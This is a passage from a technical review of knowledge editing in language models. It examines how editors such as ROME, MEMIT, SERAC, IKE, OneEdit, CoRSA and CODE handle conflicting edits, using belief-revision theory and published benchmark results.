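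Newer models give little reason to prefer fine-tuning. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, edited single facts in chat models and asked ordinary two-step questions, such as which university the founder of Microsoft attended. A language model graded how well the answers agreed with the edited fact, on a scale they converted to 0–100. They also counted how often the edited answer beat the correct one when the question concerned another subject:

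| Model and editor | Two-step answers, score | Spillover to other subjects, % of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 17.80 | 92.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEND | 9.60 | 60.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ROME | 55.00 | 15.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MEMIT | 52.00 | 18.28 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuning | 16.60 | 98.40 |
| Mistral-7B, MEND | 21.60 | 50.03 |
| Mistral-7B, ROME | 64.60 | 19.39 |
| Mistral-7B, MEMIT | 57.60 | 21.15 |

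This ranking is the opposite of the one for composite edits. ROME and MEMIT did best when the model had to combine the edit with a fact already stored in it. ROME scored 65.8 in Qwen3.5-9B, the strongest model tested, and most of the correct answers there came from step-by-step reasoning.

This doesn't mean a chat model would resolve the Hamlet clash. Ye and colleagues' questions lead the model from the edited fact to a consequence. "What language was Hamlet written in?" doesn't prompt it to recall Shakespeare, especially when edit 1 has already supplied a direct answer, "French".

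### Which fact should go

The control would show whether a model used the tied fact, but it would not show that the model should conclude Hamlet was written in German. That conclusion assumes that Shakespeare writes in only one language, and some authors write in two, as Samuel Beckett did in English and French. The Leakey rule also has an exception, the stepfather.

Li and colleagues chose their rules by following the method of Ho and colleagues, who looked up inferred facts in Wikidata before using them because the rules have exceptions. For example, students usually studied where their doctoral adviser works, but an adviser may work at several universities. Li and colleagues could not check the outcome of an edit this way, because the replacement facts are invented and no database records, for example, whom Mary Leakey would have married.

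Later benchmarks have the same difficulty. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) includes an example that changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian and then requires her husband to become Australian too, because spouses typically share a citizenship. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues found that ROME and fine-tuning did up to 24% worse on such consequences than on the edits themselves. But a model that keeps the husband British has not contradicted anything, since spouses can have different citizenships.

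Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper, philosophical objection in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*. They argue that editing a model is a form of belief revision, the problem of how a rational agent should change its beliefs in response to new information, and that editing inherits the unsolved parts of that problem. One of them is that new information often fits many possible worlds. If we learned only that Obama and Trudeau were compatriots, we couldn't tell whether both were American or both Canadian.

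Edit 2 has this effect too. If Shakespeare writes only in German, then Hamlet may be in German, or it may be in French and not by Shakespeare. A rational reviser could keep the old fact, that Hamlet is in French, and give up the tied fact, that Shakespeare wrote it. Under the classical AGM theory (named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson), the agent should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value. Hase and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on how to decide which beliefs those are.

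Some invented numbers show how much depends on prior confidence. Say an agent is 95% sure that Hamlet is Shakespeare's and 60% sure that it is in French, and treats these as independent. It then learns for certain that they cannot both be true. Of the remaining possibilities, which had a combined probability of 0.43, only 0.03 has Hamlet in French:

P(Hamlet is in French) = (0.05 × 0.60) / 0.43 ≈ 0.07

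P(Hamlet is Shakespeare's) = (0.95 × 0.40) / 0.43 ≈ 0.88

The ideal agent's confidence in the old fact falls sharply and its confidence in the tied fact barely changes, as ConflictEdit requires. If the starting figures are swapped, so that the agent is 95% sure that Hamlet is in French and 60% sure that Shakespeare wrote it, it keeps the French Hamlet and drops Shakespeare as its author. Editing often gives a fact a probability near 1, well above what the model gives to many things it learned in training. If those probabilities are read as degrees of belief, they would be a reason to give up the tied fact. Hase and colleagues caution against that reading because it isn't clear whether a model's confidence lies in its word probabilities or in what it states.

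ROME's results on GPT-J more likely reflect collateral damage than this kind of rational revision. The tied fact lost 81.02% of its probability and the old fact only 39.27%, which is roughly the pattern that rational revision would produce. But Zhang and colleagues found similar damage to facts about the edited subject that had no logical connection to the edit.

Li and colleagues' principle that only the latest change should survive has some support in the same theory. In AGM revision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* describes it, the agent adds the new sentence and removes others where consistency demands it. Edit 2 therefore stays. Accepting the new sentence is also a choice, since Fermé, in a thesis on the logic of theory change, proposes a kind of revision that does not always accept new information. But AGM does not settle whether edit 1 or the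 tied fact should be removed. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) also describes repeated revision as underspecified, because the original AGM postulates place no constraints on how a revision should depend on earlier ones.

The better defence is that an edit is an instruction from whoever maintains the model, and a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one that conflicts with it. Nobody asked to change who wrote Hamlet, and an editor is supposed to leave unedited facts alone, so edit 1 is the one to withdraw. This reasoning suits a database that someone is correcting over time, but it works less well if the maintainer meant both edits to stand, since they explicitly asked for a French Hamlet and never withdrew the request. A benchmark could avoid the ambiguity by stating with each pair that the tied fact is fixed and the relation has only one value.

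Hase and colleagues offer another approach, scoring a model against probabilities instead of strict rules. They trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on an artificial world in which some facts, such as a person's place of education and occupation, are correlated. A Bayesian model of the same data calculated how much the probability of each fact should change after an edit. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question about the same subject, the edited model gave the right answer only 1% of the time. They tested only single edits with one form of fine-tuning, but the same method could specify how much less probable the old fact and the tied fact should each become after a composite edit.

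### Three kinds of scope

Li and colleagues describe all their edit pairs in terms of editing scope, the range of inputs on which an edit should take effect. In a coverage edit, both edits have the same scope. In a reverse edit, the two scopes are linked through the reverse fact and, according to Li and colleagues, overlap completely in what they imply. In a composite edit, the scopes do not overlap, and only the tied fact connects them.

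If this were a scale of difficulty, old facts should survive composite edits most often. The conflict magnitudes for GPT-J do not follow that order:

| Editor | Coverage | Reverse | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 99.90 | 97.20 | 88.98 |
| MEND | 82.41 | 60.72 | 63.99 |
| ROME | 94.25 | 0.06 | 39.27 |
| MEMIT | 88.91 | −1.18 | 28.78 |

The logical connection between the facts is more remote in composite edits than in reverse edits, yet with three of the four editors the old fact lost more probability in composite edits. Only fine-tuning showed the opposite pattern. The scopes describe what the edits imply, but the editors change weights without representing those implications. Li and colleagues therefore suggest looking for the clash outside the model, in the rules of a knowledge graph.

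## Other editors and attempts to prevent the conflict

All four editors that Li and colleagues tested change the model's weights, so an editor that doesn't might avoid the problem. In *Editing the Mind of Giants*, a survey of the side effects of editing, Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024) checked this by running SERAC and IKE on ConflictEdit. SERAC keeps edits in a separate memory, and IKE puts them in the prompt.

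| Editor | Reverse: conflict score | Reverse: magnitude | Composite: conflict score | Composite: magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 50.89 | −0.02 | 50.84 | −0.02 |
| IKE | 58.20 | −1.00 | 50.52 | −0.99 |

The old fact lost no probability under either editor, and three of the four conflict scores are close to what guessing would give.

One possible reason is that SERAC's memory can hold "Marie's husband is Jacques" and "Jacques's wife is Maurice" as separate entries. A question about Marie's husband matches the first, and SERAC has no step that deletes an entry when a later one contradicts it. Or the edits may not have taken effect. In another test, which changes a fact and then changes it back, SERAC succeeded only 50.14% of the time, and Hsueh and colleagues suspected that it was not applying most of the edits. An editor that applied neither edit in a ConflictEdit pair would also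 score about 50 and leave the old fact's probability unchanged. Single-edit and coverage controls could distinguish these explanations, but the survey reports neither for SERAC or IKE.

IKE's result is more surprising. In earlier tests by Yao and colleagues, which the survey reproduces, IKE answered 92.96% of reversed questions correctly after a single edit, twice the rate of ROME. A model can evidently reverse a fact in its prompt. Hsueh and colleagues suggest that the prompt becomes confusing when several related facts change. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) reports a similar problem in multi-step reasoning, where models given updated facts can do worse than models given none, and their performance falls as they receive more updates.

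The survey also concludes that fine-tuning and MEND handle related edits better than IKE does. This is weak evidence, because the survey's scores for the four older editors appear under GPT-J but match Li and colleagues' explicit-mode results for GPT2-XL, apart from a difference of 0.04 in one score. Against Li and colleagues' GPT-J results, IKE's score of 58.20 on reverse edits would be higher than those of ROME (56.84) and MEMIT (55.16).

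The mode used for the new SERAC and IKE scores is also unclear. The survey's appendix defines the new fact in its implicit form. If the scores use that mode, both editors beat the four weight-changing editors on reverse edits, where none of the four scored above 15.32 in implicit mode.

Nobody appears to have published ConflictEdit results for a newer model. *UniEdit* (2025) compares its benchmark with ten earlier ones, and ConflictEdit is not among them.

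### Checking a knowledge graph before editing

*OneEdit* (Zhang, Xi and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype that includes the knowledge-graph check Li and colleagues suggested. It shares three authors with the ConflictEdit paper, though not Zhoubo Li. The system keeps a knowledge graph alongside the main model and edits both. A small language model turns a request such as "Change the President of the USA to Biden" into a triple, and a controller compares the triple with the graph. An editor such as MEMIT then changes the main model. The system saves the change from each edit so that it can subtract it later.

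One algorithm handles direct contradictions. Given a new triple (s, r, o), it does one of three things:

1. If the graph has a triple with the same subject and relation but another object, it subtracts the saved edit for that triple, replaces the triple in the graph and edits the model.
2. If the graph has nothing for that subject and relation, it adds the triple and edits the model.
3. If the graph already has the triple, it leaves the model alone.

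A second algorithm handles relations that have a reverse, such as "husband" and "wife". It builds the reversed triple, adds both triples to the graph and writes both into the model.

In the example of Marie and Jacques, edit 1 now records both (Marie, husband, Jacques) and (Jacques, wife, Marie). The graph therefore already has an entry with the same subject and relation as edit 2, (Jacques, wife, Maurice). This turns the reverse clash into a direct contradiction, which the first algorithm can detect. It subtracts the edit that made Marie the wife of Jacques, and the system writes the new marriage in both directions.

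Removing (Marie, husband, Jacques), the fact that most needs to go, is still a problem because neither of the new triples has Marie as its subject, and the published algorithms do not specify that withdrawing one direction of a fact also withdraws the other. The system would have to save both directions as one edit, or follow the reverse link when it rolls an edit back. In the team's example, Ivana Trump marries Ricardo Mazzuchelli, and the team assumes that the outdated marriage to Donald Trump is removed in both directions.

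Rollback also works only on facts that the system wrote. Subtracting edit 1 would restore Pierre as Marie's husband, but a fact from the model's original training has no saved edit to subtract.

The subtraction is also not always exact, although Zhang, Xi and colleagues describe it as perfect. ROME calculates each edit from the current weights, which include all earlier edits. Let θ₁ be the change that edit 1 made to the weight matrix, and let k₂ and v₂ be the subject's key and intended value in a later edit. Once the system subtracts θ₁, k₂ retrieves v₂ − θ₁k₂ instead of v₂. The error is small if the two subjects' keys have little in common, but it could build up over many rollbacks.

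Zhang, Xi and colleagues tested the system on two datasets of their own, about American politicians and academic figures, which they built from roughly 500 Wikidata entities. To simulate several users, they had each user in turn change the same fact to something different, and then asked the reversed question. These are the shares of correct answers:

| Model and number of users | MEMIT alone | OneEdit with MEMIT |
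|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two users | 0.156 | 0.849 |
| GPT-J, three users | 0.544 | 0.856 |
| Qwen2-7B, two users | 0.560 | 0.862 |
| Qwen2-7B, three users | 0.544 | 0.859 |

The very large improvement on GPT-J with two users may be overstated, because the figure of 0.156 for MEMIT is suspicious. MEMIT scored 0.581 on the politicians after a single edit and 0.544 with three users, and there is no obvious reason why a third conflicting edit would raise the score. The table also gives exactly 0.156 for ROME. A gain of about 0.3, as in the other three rows, is a safer estimate.

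The gain comes from writing the reversed fact directly, so the model does not have to infer it. This is a valid way to get the right answer, but with two users on GPT-J, accuracy on the edited prompt itself fell from 0.998 with MEMIT alone to 0.833 with OneEdit. According to Zhang, Xi and colleagues, performance drops when the small language model extracts the wrong triple or the graph lacks the relevant facts.

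They also ran OneEdit with GRACE, which leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edited internal states in a separate codebook. Models edited with GRACE alone answered none of the reversed questions correctly, even after a single edit. When OneEdit supplied the reversed facts, GPT-J answered 80.2% correctly with two users.

These tests apply coverage edits, not reverse edits, and they do not measure how much probability the model still assigns to the old fact. The team did not run ConflictEdit. The system's two categories of conflict do not cover composite edits, because it uses logical rules to add an edit's consequences but not to search for contradictions. An edit could therefore change Shakespeare's language to German while the language of Hamlet stays French.

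### When nobody can compare the edits

OneEdit's controller needs access to every edit. In *CollabEdit*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider organisations that edit copies of one model and share the resulting weight changes, but keep the edits themselves private. Two organisations may assign different objects to the same subject and relation, and the server that merges their changes cannot compare the triples to detect the conflict.

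Zheng and colleagues rely on the organisations to report edits that don't seem to work. The server then keeps one of the conflicting edits by a fixed rule, such as first come, first served, and the organisation that made that edit strengthens it with related facts. In a test with 1,000 conflicting pairs, the model gave the chosen answer 37% of the time before this procedure and 77.6% after. GPT-3.5 generated the competing answers. In the paper's example, the two answers are "data migration" and "data transfer", so some of the clashes may be mild.

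The method covers only conflicts within one round of editing. Zheng and colleagues assume that later rounds need no such procedure because a later edit overwrites an earlier one. ConflictEdit's coverage controls largely support this assumption when edits share a subject and relation, but its reverse edits show that the assumption fails when the subjects differ. Zheng and colleagues leave composite conflicts for future work.

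A language model could also look for contradictions itself, without a graph or a list of rules. Guo, Sun and colleagues give reasons for caution about this in *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (AAAI 2026). Their system breaks a question into smaller ones, answers each, and retrieves the most relevant edit from a store. It then has to decide whether that edit should replace the model's answer.

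In one of their examples, a model correctly identifies Mozart as the composer of *The Marriage of Figaro*, but the system retrieves an edit about the author of *The Little Prince*. If the judge wrongly classifies this edit as a contradiction, the system replaces Mozart with Saint-Exupéry, and the remaining steps are about the wrong person. The judge also misses real contradictions, because language models tend to favor information that agrees with their existing knowledge.

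Guo and colleagues compared several judges:

| Judge | Correct judgements, % | Time per judgement, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5 | 4.25 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 87.0 | 8.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.5 | 1.58 |
| Small classifier trained to detect contradiction | 92.0 | 0.09 |

When Llama-3-8B replaced the small classifier, the system's accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 53.1% to 38.1%. Even with the small classifier, errors accumulate over several steps. If each judgement has a 92% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all four judgements in a four-step question are right about 72% of the time.

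These judgements are also easier than the ones ConflictEdit would need. Guo and colleagues compare an edit with the model's answer to a question, usually about the same subject. To detect a reverse clash, a judge would have to identify that two statements about different people concern the same marriage. For a composite clash, it would also need the tied fact, which appears in neither edit.

### Removing the old answer

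Other methods try to weaken the old answer as they write the new one. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *CoME*, add a subtraction step to MEMIT and to PMET, a related editor. For each edit, they calculate two changes to the model's internal state: δ, which would make it give the new answer, and δ′, which would make it give the old one. Both come from the same prompt, so both also include general language ability that the model needs. The team estimates this shared part, δ″, and leaves it in place. If z is the state that would produce the new answer, the adjusted state is:

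z′ = z − α(δ′ − δ″)

The constant α controls the strength of the subtraction, and they set it to 0.1. To protect other facts, they apply the subtraction only to the 20% of values where it is largest.

The gains are small. After 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, the method raised MEMIT's success on paraphrases from 88.6% to 91.1% but lowered locality from 73.7% to 73.2%. With LLaMA-3 on another dataset, it reduced MEMIT's success on the edited prompts from 65.5% to 64.5%.

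Jung and colleagues tested new facts only against facts from the model's original training. Their method also targets the old answer to the same prompt, so for edit 2 it would weaken "Marie" as an answer to "Jacques's wife is". It would weaken "Jacques" as an answer to "Marie's husband is" only if someone first identified that old fact and added it to the edit.

Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, want edits to last through later training. They train a small set of added weights and define the margin m as the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one. After a successful edit, m has some positive value γ. If later training changes the weights by Δ, the margin is at least:

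γ + ∇m·Δ − (κ/2)‖Δ‖²

Here ∇m is the slope of the margin, and κ limits how sharply that slope can change nearby. The old answer cannot return as long as the bound is above zero. Suppose γ is 2, the slope term is −0.5 and ‖Δ‖² is 1. With κ = 4 the bound is −0.5, so the old answer could return, but with κ = 1 the bound is 1.0 and the edit is safe.

Nobody knows in advance which direction later training will take, so the method, CoRSA, works on the margin γ and on κ. To widen the margin, it directly trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one. To reduce κ, it searches for weights that still perform well after a small, deliberately harmful change. These two training goals can pull the weights in opposite directions, so CoRSA removes the parts that conflict.

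On Qwen-3-4B, the method left fewer old answers than ordinary training of the added weights (LoRA) or MEMIT. The first three columns give the percentage of paraphrased prompts that still produced the old answer after one batch of edits. The last gives the percentage of cases in which an old answer came back after training on a second, different dataset:

| Method | CounterFact | ZsRE | MQuAKE | Old answer returned later |
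|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 9.81 | 6.80 | 3.57 | 17.09 |
| MEMIT | 8.58 | 8.32 | 5.50 | 12.68 |
| CoRSA | 1.28 | 2.21 | 0.03 | 7.72 |

The last column is consistent with the finding of Holmov and colleagues that edits can suppress a fact without erasing it, but these old answers again come from original training. Nguyen and colleagues also tested chains of updates to facts that change over time, such as who runs Amazon. These updates are closer to coverage edits than to reverse or composite edits.

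The method might even make a reverse clash worse, because it is meant to help an edit survive later updates, and in a knowledge conflict the earlier edit should not survive. Training on edit 2 would make "Marie" less likely as the wife of Jacques, but the wide margin from edit 1 would still protect "Jacques" as the husband of Marie. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this case.

AlphaEdit limits how much a new edit can disturb what the model already knows. *AlphaEdit+* (2026) revises the method to give earlier edits less protection when they conflict with a new one. This is closer to what ConflictEdit requires, but it can help with reverse or composite conflicts only if the method detects conflicts between edits to different subjects.

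### Teaching the model why a fact changed

*From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes giving the model a reason for the change. The team, led by Shuaike Li and unconnected with the ConflictEdit paper, starts from a failure they call self-refutation, which short answers can hide. An edited model asked where the Eiffel Tower is may answer "Rome" and then explain that it is really in Paris. The team uses another language model to count such cases.

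On LLaMA-3.1-8B, plain questions produced self-refutation in 4.1% to 29.3% of cases, depending on the editor. The team also used a harder question that mentions both the old and new answers and asks the model to elaborate. The share of cases with a failure on either question reached 47.3% for one fine-tuning method and nearly 30% for AlphaEdit.

They then forced an unedited model to begin its response with the new fact. Qwen-2.5-7B went on to contradict that opening in 95.6% of cases. When they also supplied a short story explaining the change, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%.

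Shuaike Li and colleagues read the 95.6% as proof that overwriting isolated facts is flawed in principle. That goes too far, since the model had not been edited and would be expected to correct a false statement. The effect of the story is more informative, because it shows that a model accepts a surprising fact much more readily when it is given an explanation of how the fact came about.

Their method, CODE, trains the model to do this without the story in the prompt. A copy of the model with the story in its prompt acts as the teacher. The student first learns from the teacher's best explanations, then writes its own while training moves its word probabilities towards the teacher's. When asked about single edited facts, LLaMA-3.1-8B refuted itself in 6.5% of cases after CODE and 29.4% after AlphaEdit. On two-step questions that built on those facts, it was right 67.0% of the time after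 CODE and 14.0% after AlphaEdit. Qwen-2.5-7B refuted itself in 5.8% of cases after the full method and 54.4% after the same training without the story. On one graphics card, a single edit took 569 seconds, and a batch of 90 took 55 seconds per edit.

A story could be especially useful when edits clash, because it can name the fact that no longer holds. "Jacques divorced Marie and married Maurice" mentions Marie, whom "Jacques's wife is Maurice" leaves out. A story could also show which fact to give up in a composite edit. If Shakespeare moved to Germany and rewrote his plays, Hamlet should be in German, but if scholars found that someone else wrote Hamlet, it can stay in French. Someone would have to know which story is true and write it. Shuaike Li and colleagues tested new facts only against what the models had learned in training, so it is still unknown whether a story would make a model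 drop an earlier edit.
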